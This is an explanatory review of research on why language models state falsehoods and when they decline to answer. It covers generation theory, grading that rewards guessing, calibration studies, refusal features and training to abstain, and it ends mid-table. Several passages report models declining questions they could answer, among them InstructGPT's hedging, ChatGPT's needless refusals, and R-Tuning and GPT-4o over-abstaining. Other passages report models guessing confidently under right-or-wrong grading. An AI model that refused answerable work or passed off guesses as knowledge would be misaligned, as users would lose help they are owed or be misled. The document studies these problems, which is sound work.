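A system that declines everything is useless, so it would help to know how much a system must give up to avoid errors. In a separate line of theory, *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a version of this problem as a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly picks a language, defined as an infinite set of strings, from a list that may also be infinite. It reveals the strings one at a time, and after each one the algorithm must produce a new string from the same language. Any string outside the language is invalid, but the algorithm is never told whether its own strings are valid.

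Mark Gold showed in 1967 that in a similar game no algorithm can reliably work out which language the adversary chose. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that producing valid new strings is much easier. For any such list, there is an algorithm that eventually makes no more mistakes.

For example, suppose there are two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length, and every string so far has had even length. The algorithm can't know which language is the true one, but another string of even length is valid in both. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the method for longer lists. The algorithm looks at candidates that contain every string revealed so far, arranges some of them so that each is a subset of the one before, and picks a string from one of the innermost. After enough rounds, the true language is in the sequence,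 and any candidate after it contains only valid strings because it is a subset of the true language.

The algorithm becomes safer by narrowing the range of strings it generates. If the adversary had chosen all strings, an algorithm that stuck to even lengths would miss half of the possible lengths. In general, it may draw from an ever smaller part of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan observe that the algorithm generates too broadly early on, making errors similar to hallucinations, and later becomes too narrow. They left open whether this loss of range was necessary.

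Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of languages, no model in a large class can have breadth and also never produce anything invalid. A model has breadth if, given enough training data, it can produce every valid string it has not yet seen. If a model had both properties, its possible outputs would match the true language. An observer could then identify the language by checking which strings the model could produce, but identifying the language is known to be impossible for these collections. The check is always possible for models that write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, including chatbots that use other software. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) studied the same question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, and Kalavasis and colleagues credit them with a collection for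 which no generator of any kind can have both properties.

The conflict disappears if the model also learns from invalid strings labelled as invalid. It can then achieve breadth without falsehood for every collection on a list of this sort. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback after the first stage of training. However, the guarantee assumes an unlimited supply of correct labels, and the contractors and crowdworkers who rated early assistants often couldn't tell whether a statement was true.

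The analogy with declining is also fairly loose. A string the algorithm never produces resembles a question that a chatbot never answers, but nobody in the game has asked for that string. The main theorems also concern perfect performance, with no invalid output and no omissions. A developer would rather know how many right answers a system has to withhold to avoid a given number of wrong ones. Kalavasis and colleagues list a question of this kind as open, asking how much of the language a model must still miss if it may hallucinate at some fixed rate. Kleinberg and Wei have since made progress on a variant, with an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial part of the language.

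### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The theorem about base models doesn't explain why so many falsehoods survive later training, which is supposed to remove them. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests, most of which give zero points for both mistakes and abstentions. This makes k zero in the decision rule, so the threshold is also zero. A guess with one chance in a thousand of being right earns 0.001 points on average, while declining earns none. Since some possible answer always has at least a small chance of being right, declining is never the best choice. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still earns more on average than declining whenever the search fails.

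The researchers found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which has language models grade replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Even this scale may favor guessing, because a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that language models used as graders tend to prefer longer answers and miss subtle mistakes. A fluent wrong answer may therefore earn the point, which makes guessing even more attractive.

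The theorem proves which policy scores best on such a test, but not that the tests made real models behave as they do. To support that second claim, Kalai and colleagues observe that developers use scores to choose between models, training data and methods. A technique that makes a model more honest but lowers its headline score will have trouble getting adopted. This seems likely enough, but it is a claim about how companies make decisions, and the theorem is not evidence for it.

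### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to tell the model so. In the 2025 version, each test question would come with a notice to answer only above some level of confidence t, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 version has it.)

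Some exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' examples include India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Their proposal is new in stating the penalty inside the question and in applying it to the main tests that developers compete on, rather than adding another specialist hallucination test that few people look at.

Systems A and B show why it helps to state the penalty. If it is hidden, A scores higher when the grader chooses a low penalty and B scores higher when the grader chooses a high one, so developers could keep arguing about which penalty is fair. A system told the penalty could answer every question when there is none and decline 30 questions when each mistake loses a point, matching the better of the two each time. The researchers call this ability to adjust "behavioral calibration".

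The revised paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, calls such questions "open rubric" and mostly describes the same incentive as partial credit, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way of reducing errors on four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice and declined if it judged that the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, even though they made fewer mistakes. GPT-5's accuracy, for instance, fell from 49% to 42%. When the question stated how answers would be scored, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

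The comparison at a stated penalty of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. In that case, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined, so there was little reason for accuracy to fall. The results with penalties above zero are better evidence. For GPT-5 with a penalty of 1, the average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

The experiment also revealed a problem with the proposal: stating the penalty makes the test fairer, but a model still has to learn to act on it. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the added check, even though the instructions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

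### Objections to the account

Midwest Frontier AI's *Lack of Guessing Penalties* finds the explanation reasonable but points out a gap. Language models sometimes summarize a user's document incorrectly, even though the right answer is in the text. The theorem about base models can cover this, because it applies to any set of errors, and Kalai and colleagues discuss mistakes about the user's own text, such as the miscounted letters. But the argument about grading doesn't help much, because a model may garble a document with high confidence, and rewarding it for declining when unsure would not change the result. The details that InstructGPT made up in summaries could easily be errors of this kind.

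People also dispute whether training already punishes wrong guesses. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a popular version of the account, in which training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones. Readers replied that this is wrong about next-word prediction, where the penalty is larger the less probability a model gives to the word that actually came next.

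The readers are right that pretraining penalizes the model, and the theorem about base models depends on that penalty. But the penalty is for failing to match the text, not for asserting something false. A model that doesn't know a date, in a sentence that clearly calls for one, is penalized least if it spreads its probability over many dates. When it has to write something, it samples one of them. One reader doubted that anyone has a clear idea of what penalizing a guess would mean during pretraining. That reader thought later training was a more promising place to do it, and expected that the big companies were already doing so to some extent.

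Several readers also objected that real exams do penalize guessing. One who writes zoology exams gives 1 point for a correct answer and takes off 0.3 for a wrong one. That practice supports the proposal, but it also shows how easy it is to set the penalty too low. With a penalty of 0.3, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 23%, so a blind guess between four options would still gain slightly on average.

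A more serious difficulty is that people using a chatbot rarely say how confident it should be before it answers. A model could learn to follow such instructions in tests and still guess whenever they are absent. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. They suggest that such tests could measure whether a model recognizes how serious a mistake would be without being told, provided that the hidden scores suit the situation. Someone would then have to put a number on each kind of harm, which stating the penalty was meant to avoid.

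The scoring is also crude for longer answers. The basic framework counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is entirely false. Kalai and colleagues accept this and reply that three outcomes are at least better than two.

### Guess, lie or confabulation

Alexander's main complaint is about the word "hallucination", which he thinks makes AI systems look either mad or incomprehensible. He would rather call these errors guesses. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions, which some of his classmates thought dishonest. But when a history test asked who had negotiated a land purchase, he was too embarrassed to write "John Smith", even though he reckons the most common name had about one chance in 10,000 of being right. He argues that a model has no such embarrassment, and that over an enormous amount of training even absurd guesses are sometimes rewarded. By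 the decision rule, "John Smith" is worth writing only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a ten-thousandth of a point.

He originally planned to call the errors lies, because researchers have found internal signs associated with deception in models that were making things up. Friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model isn't hiding a better answer, since "John Smith" is its best guess.

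Some Astral Codex Ten readers preferred "confabulation", a term from psychology for false memories or explanations that a person produces without meaning to deceive or realizing they are false. They weren't convinced that a model knows when it is guessing. Another reader distrusted any new name, since renaming something with a bad reputation can be a way to make people forget why it had one. *Worth Reading* (2026), a short response on the blog ipSpace, instead treats the existing word, "hallucination", as the marketing trick, because nobody is to blame for a hallucination, whereas a company can be held responsible for a product that makes shameless guesses.

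"Guess" is a good word for what happened with Kalai's birthday, where a model gave three different dates in three attempts. It fits less well when a model repeats a widespread misconception. If the same mistake appears many times in the training data, the model may assign it a very high probability, so the false answer would clear any reasonable threshold and a penalty would not prevent it. "Guess" also suggests that something inside the model distinguishes an answer that is unlikely to be right from a fact it has learned. "Confabulation" does not suggest this, and if it is the more accurate term, a model could be told the exact penalty for every error and still be unable to tell when to decline.

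## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Penalizing wrong answers helps only if the model's internal state differs when it is about to be wrong. This is plausible for a birthday, since a model that spreads its probability over 365 dates is in a different state from one that puts nearly all of it on a single date. But a language model assigns probabilities to words, not to claims. A model that reliably identifies the first US president may still give "Washington" a low probability, because much of the probability goes to "George Washington". Researchers therefore looked for ways to measure confidence in the claim itself.

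### Asking a model to check its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of four sizes in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). At first they avoided the wording problem by using multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter. The largest model was well calibrated on these questions.

A multiple-choice question only requires the model to compare the options with each other. The researchers then replaced the last option with "none of the above", so the model also had to judge whether any of the other options was right. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. The model chose the new option too seldom, and showing it twenty worked examples did not help. Choosing "none of the above" is the closest a model can come to declining in such a test, so this was an early sign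 that a model can rank answers well and still be biased towards giving one.

For questions without options, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Without worked examples, these probabilities clustered around 50% and were of little use. With twenty examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models than their own, which makes sense because a model's own mistakes are answers it rates as plausible.

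Their other method estimated confidence before the model had answered at all. The model attempted each question 30 times, and the share of correct attempts became the target. The researchers then trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict that share from the question alone. (The share does not always reflect knowledge. A model asked for any composite number up to 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.)

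The table gives the chance that a question the model can usually answer receives higher confidence than one it usually can't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every kind except word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
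| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The signal carried over surprisingly well from trivia to arithmetic, but only weakly to the other tasks. It was also often poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, the largest model gave uniformly low confidence to story completions, so a threshold that worked for trivia would have made it decline many that it could have completed correctly.

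### Stating confidence in words

A chatbot's users don't see its internal probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after each answer, as in "Confidence: 61%". They used arithmetic because GPT-3 was much less accurate on some types of problem than others. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type and used that percentage as the confidence label for every answer of that type. This is crude, since 10 × 10 = 100 could get a low label just because GPT-3 was bad at multiplying two-digit numbers.

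The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. Using a fixed percentage chosen from the training questions was off by 31 points. On multiplication and division, however, the model was off by 19 points and the fixed percentage by only 8.5.

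Lin and colleagues conclude that the skill generalized reasonably well to both tests. But on multiplication and division, the model roughly tied with the fixed percentage on a different measure, which also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, so a user would have learned about as much from the same number printed beside every answer. The result for questions with several answers is more encouraging. GPT-3 was also nearly as well calibrated after seeing 50 examples in its prompt as after the full training, which suggests that much of the information was already in the model.

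### Calibration before and after assistant training

These experiments mostly used base models rather than the assistants the public uses. Kadavath and colleagues ran a quick check on a model further trained with human feedback and found that it looked badly miscalibrated. Such training shifts probability towards whichever reply earns the most reward, so the most likely option gets too much. The researchers largely corrected this by raising the model's "temperature" to 2.5, which spread probability more evenly over the options. The same value worked on three different tests.

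OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar loss in GPT-4. On part of MMLU, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before assistant training and 7.4 after. Both figures come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how assured GPT-4 sounded in conversation. Anthropic's result suggests that this kind of training can distort a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. If so, a developer who can see the probabilities may be able to correct them, unlike a user who sees only the text.

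### Familiar names and the default refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), which describes in detail what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers a question. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognizable, such as a place or a kind of name, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

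Haiku declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a set of "can't answer" features is active from the start and pushes the model to reply that it lacks the information. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies that he plays basketball. If it is about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, nothing suppresses them and the model declines.

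The researchers tested this by changing the features while the model was running. When they switched on the "known answer" features or switched off the "can't answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku quite consistently replied that he played chess. The features therefore help cause the refusal.

The mechanism also explains a common kind of confident error, in which a name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model has not learned the fact in question. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the test and a less familiar name. This account rests on a small set of examples in one model, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation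 for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in openly released models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known names of all four types, and another responded to unknown ones. The first was active for "Yellow Submarine" and *12 Angry Men*, and the second was active for "Turquoise Submarine" and *20 Angry Men*.

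When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined almost all of 100 questions, and it also declined one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about a player who did not exist, but reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions. Both interventions were roughly twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. The researchers also stopped the model from producing the unknown-name signal, which is a better test of its ordinary behaviour, and its refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1.

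Haiku declines unless the name is familiar, whereas the Gemma experiments suggest an active signal for unfamiliar names. That signal also made the model pay less attention to the name at the stage where it normally retrieves facts about the named entity. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model, yet the same features controlled refusals in the assistant. Assistant training apparently linked "I don't know" to a familiarity signal that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

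### Whether confidence decides if a model answers

Recognizing a name differs from being confident in a particular answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether models use this confidence when they decline to answer. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test and gave 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma 3 27B.

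The models first had to pick one of four options. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, after correcting it with a temperature fitted on separate questions. The corrections were large, with temperatures of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

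The less confident a model was the first time, the more likely it was to decline the second time. For GPT-4o, confidence was a much better predictor of declining than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easy it was to find relevant text in Wikipedia. The models differed greatly in how much confidence they needed to answer, as these results for three of them show.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 27B |
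|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when forced to choose | 64% | 68% | 55% |
| Questions declined | 57% | 82% | 27% |
| Accuracy when answering | 69% | 77% | 57% |
| Share of declined questions it would have got right | 60% | 66% | 50% |
| Confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or decline | 77% | 74% | about 39% |

If each model is assumed to have kept its original answers, the published counts give its accuracy on the questions it answered and the share of declined questions it would have got right. On that assumption, the models declined rather indiscriminately. GPT-4o would have been right on 60% of the questions it declined, not far below its 69% on those it answered. Per hundred questions, it lost about 34 right answers by declining and avoided 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about one and a half times the reward for a right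 one. Gemma, by contrast, answered too readily, often when it was more likely to be wrong than right.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. They then added or subtracted the average difference while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Gemma normally declined about 28% of these. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised that to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed little by comparison, from 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of the 500 to 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them.

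The intervention clearly controls whether Gemma declines to answer, but it is less clear that it does so by changing Gemma's confidence in the answer. The researchers selected the confident examples partly by how little probability Gemma gave to declining, so adding the difference may have changed that probability directly.

In the last part of the study, the prompt told the models to decline when their confidence was below a stated threshold. They declined more often as the threshold rose, but not by a matching amount. At a stated threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was already as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Kalai and colleagues found the reverse with stated penalties, where models declined too seldom. The wording may explain the difference, since declining in Kumaran's test meant asking an all-knowing adviser, which sounds more attractive than admitting ignorance. Wording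 did matter for Gemma, which barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that worked.

### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

Three months later, the same lead author published *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), which seems to support the opposite conclusion. The study tested eight models, four of which reason in writing before they answer. Each model answered a question and reported its confidence, and was told only afterwards that it could either send the answer to a user or reply "I don't know".

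Stated confidence predicted which answers the model would stand by better than it predicted which answers were right, though an estimate of being right should mainly predict the latter. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, the difference averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, test and wording. The probabilities of the answer options showed no such difference on average.

A simple cut-off could explain part of this. If a model declines whenever its confidence falls below a set level, its confidence will closely predict whether it declines, even if it poorly predicts whether the model's answers are correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the models that don't reason in writing, the remainder still predicted the decision to decline, with a typical score of 0.64, but its score for predicting correctness was 0.49, about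 chance.

This argument depends on the assumption that the option probabilities capture nearly all of a model's evidence about whether its answer is right. The assumption is reasonable for the simpler models, where those probabilities were the best predictor of correctness. It is doubtful for models that reason in writing, because stated confidence was the better predictor in four of the seven cases where both measures were available.

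Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before any mention of declining. Using the model's internal activity at that moment, a simple classifier scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer, but only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was right.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the option probabilities did, and changing internal activity linked to confidence changed how often a model declined to answer. They disagree about what that confidence represents. The March paper treats abstention as a model acting on an estimate of whether it is right. According to the June paper, a model's stated confidence largely reflects its readiness to stand by an answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. In the March study, GPT-4o declined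 many questions it could have answered, which fits the June interpretation quite well. A developer who makes a model decline whenever its stated confidence is low may therefore get mostly the same choices the model would have made anyway.

### Teaching confidence from graded answers

Training can make a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answer is right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) collected answers from openly released Llama 2 and Mistral models to questions from many existing tests, and marked each answer right or wrong. They trained each model to predict the mark from the question and the answer. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters, and a constraint kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. Without that constraint, the average calibration error was 30 percentage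 points instead of 11.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked better than asking a model how sure it was, and using more than 5,000 brought little further gain. The researchers also left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate network to read its internal activity. This did well enough on multiple-choice questions but clearly worse when the model had to write its own answer. The version that trained the language model itself also worked on subjects its training had barely covered, and it gave lower confidence to questions that have no answer.

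The models learned something short of self-knowledge. Mistral was better at judging Llama 2's answers than Llama 2 was. The method also still worked moderately well when the researchers swapped the answers in the training data for other, incorrect ones but kept the original marks, so the models must have learned partly which questions tend to be answered wrongly. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models predicted their own success somewhat better than another model's, but the advantage was small. Whether a warning comes from self-knowledge or from recognizing hard questions makes little difference when deciding whether to decline, and a company could even use one model to check another.

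### What a threshold can achieve

Most of the signals described here score between about 0.6 and 0.8 on questions unlike those used to train them. The table shows what such scores would mean in practice if System A from the earlier example, which got 60 questions right and 40 wrong, declined to give the 30 answers in which it had least confidence. It assumes that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers.

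| Score of the confidence signal | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 18 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 26 |

System B, which lost five right answers and avoided 25 wrong ones, would need a signal that scores nearly 0.9. With a score of 0.7, abstention still removes more errors than right answers, but it also removes many useful answers. The model would still repeat popular misconceptions to which it assigns high confidence.

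A model may have a fairly good internal signal that its answer is wrong and still give that answer. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature in a small Gemma assistant that was active in text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a news report on a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Among questions the assistant answered rather than declined, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 about a person or film it had no facts about, and whether it was sure it knew them, it leaned towards "yes".

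How readily a model declines also seems to depend on more than what it knows. GPT-4o and DeepSeek got similar shares of the SimpleQA questions right when forced to choose, but DeepSeek declined far more of them. Kumaran and colleagues gave the same cautious instruction to Llama 3.1 70B, but it declined only 4% of the time, so they left it out of their analysis. These differences most likely come from how each developer trained its assistant.

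## What happens when models are trained to decline

OpenAI found early on that training can easily make a model cautious about the wrong questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes an example in which InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict this because there were too many factors, then listed some possibilities, ending with the complete destruction of the pumpkin. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility". The contractors may therefore have preferred replies that hedged, and the model learned that preference in training.

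InstructGPT still made things up while hedging. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer and no hard scientific evidence, but it also cited unnamed experts who believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers picked both questions to illustrate faults and did not count how often such replies occurred.

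In its launch note for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) gave three reasons why confident errors were hard to fix. First, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Second, the reinforcement learning stage had no way to check whether a reply was true. Third, the written demonstrations misled the model, because the best reply depends on what the model knows, but the people writing the demonstrations could only go by what they knew themselves. OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the user slightly rephrased the question.

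### Checking answers against a quotation

DeepMind, then Google's sister company, had already tried giving raters evidence to check. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the pages it finds and writes many candidate answers, each with a word-for-word quotation from those pages. A smaller "reward model", trained to predict human ratings, picks the best answer. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it.

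The researchers trained GopherCite always to answer, then added the ability to decline by replacing the chosen answer with "I don't know" whenever its score fell below a cut-off. This worked better than using a cut-off on the probability GopherCite itself assigned to the answer.

Researchers tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions with short answers, from the Natural Questions collection, and 121 requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". When GopherCite answered everything, raters approved 80% of the short answers and 67% of the explanations. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, approval of the remaining answers rose to about 90% and 80%.

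Out of every hundred short questions, the cut-off removed about 13 bad answers and 17 good ones. Out of every hundred explanations, it removed about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. Losing some good answers to short questions was unavoidable, because a system that would answer only 20 in a hundred badly must lose at least ten good answers if it declines 30. Declining that many short questions makes sense only if a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good.

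GopherCite's answers could be false even when a quotation supported them. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. The cut-off would probably have let many of these errors through, because the reward model was trained on ratings of the same kind of support.

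### Teaching a model answers it does not know

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, John Schulman explained how written demonstrations can train a model to make up answers. He compared what a base model has learned to a graph of connected facts, and further training to learning a procedure for reading answers off the graph. If a training example gives the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to give answers that are in the graph. If an example gives *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph does not contain it, the model learns to produce a title anyway, even though the example is correct. Conversely, Schulman said, training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information.

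Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They took questions from a public database of facts, such as who founded a movement or where a place is. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they collected 170 of its answers to each one, using ten sets of worked examples. They counted a fact as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized sets of facts with different shares of unknown ones.

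The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best moment, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on new questions. In the most extreme case, a copy trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% right at the early stopping point on test questions that the base model had answered reliably, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. A copy trained equally long on well-known facts got 98.4%. Since these models always answered, they gave a wrong answer to every question they could no longer get right. The harm also spread to types of question missing from the training set. For example, learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming founders.

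These results match Schulman's prediction but don't fully establish his explanation. The model may have learned to make up answers, or it may have overwritten old facts while memorizing new ones, and both would lower its score in the same way. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model. Their practical advice, to stop training early or leave out facts the model doesn't know, holds under either explanation.

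### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

A developer can also keep the unknown questions and change the answers. Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the facts were unknown, replacing the answers to that half with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That is 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with 43 and 57 for a model trained on all the true answers. Training it to decline therefore lost about seven right answers and avoided 35 wrong ones, nearly the same ratio as System B's five and 25. Long training also did much less damage than it did with the original answers, and accuracy on the questions the model answered did not fall.

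Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had used a similar method on three early open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). Each model answered every training question once, and they compared its answer with the correct one. In their main version, every training example kept the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had not. In a variant, they replaced the answers to questions the model got wrong with phrases such as "The answer is unknown". Later papers call both procedures R-Tuning, so their comparisons with it can refer to different methods.

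The variant shows the downside of declining more directly. The table compares it, for the largest model, with ordinary training on all the correct answers. ParaRel consists of questions about simple facts, such as a politician's citizenship, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. "New" topics are ones the training set did not cover.

| Test, per 100 questions | Declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
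|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 70 | 19 | 51 |
| MMLU, familiar topics | 57 | 19 | 39 |
| MMLU, new topics | 52 | 19 | 33 |

On familiar ParaRel topics, training the model to decline removed as many right answers as wrong ones, probably because of how the training examples were labeled. Before any training, the model got only 42% of these questions right, so most of the examples were probably labeled "unknown", and the trained model answered 44% of the test. But ordinary training raised the same model's accuracy to 67%. It could state many of these facts after that training, so a single failed attempt was poor evidence that it didn't know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues labeled a question "unknown" only after 170 failed attempts, and their model would have correctly answered only about one in six of the questions it declined. The models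 and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that over-abstention depends heavily on how strictly a developer defines "unknown".

Meta used a related method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that training after the first stage should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took passages from the original training text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, answer it several times, and judge the answers. They used the results to train the model to answer questions it knew about and refuse those it was unsure of. This avoids the problem with human demonstrators, because the questions come from text the model has seen and its answers show what it retained. But because Llama 3 also judges the answers, it may accept some of its own errors as correct. The developers added a small set of human-labelled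 examples on sensitive topics, partly because the original text was sometimes wrong or contradictory.

### How a penalty changes what the model does

Relabelled examples fix in advance which questions the model should decline. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model try different replies and adjusts it based on their scores. In a common version, the model writes several replies to the same question, each of which is given a reward. Training then makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

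Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer incurs a penalty. The model writes eight replies to each of two questions. For the hard question, two replies are right, four are wrong and two decline. For the easier one, five are right, one is wrong and two decline. With a penalty of 1, the average reward on the hard question is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25. "I don't know" scores 0.25 more than that, so training makes the model more likely to decline. The table gives the same calculation for other penalties.

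| Penalty for a wrong answer | Hard question: "I don't know" against the average | Easier question: "I don't know" against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.63 |
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 5 | +2.25 | 0 |
| 10 | +4.75 | +0.63 |

With no penalty, training discourages declining on both questions. With a penalty of 1, the model learns to decline the hard question and answer the easier one, and with a penalty of 10 it learns to decline both. At a penalty of 5, training neither encourages nor discourages declining the easier question, because five of the six attempted answers were right (83%), which is exactly the threshold for that penalty. The training signal depends on the model's success rate within the group, so nobody has to specify what the model knows, and the signal changes as the model improves.

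### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this scheme with a penalty of 1. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a language model judging the answers. They tested the models on CRAG and three other sets, both from memory and with retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained versions of the same models with a two-level reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and other versions with "I don't know" as the label for questions the model had missed in all 256 attempts. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over the four sets. Nearly all the remaining replies were abstentions.

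| Right / wrong | Llama, from memory | Llama, with documents | Qwen, from memory | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
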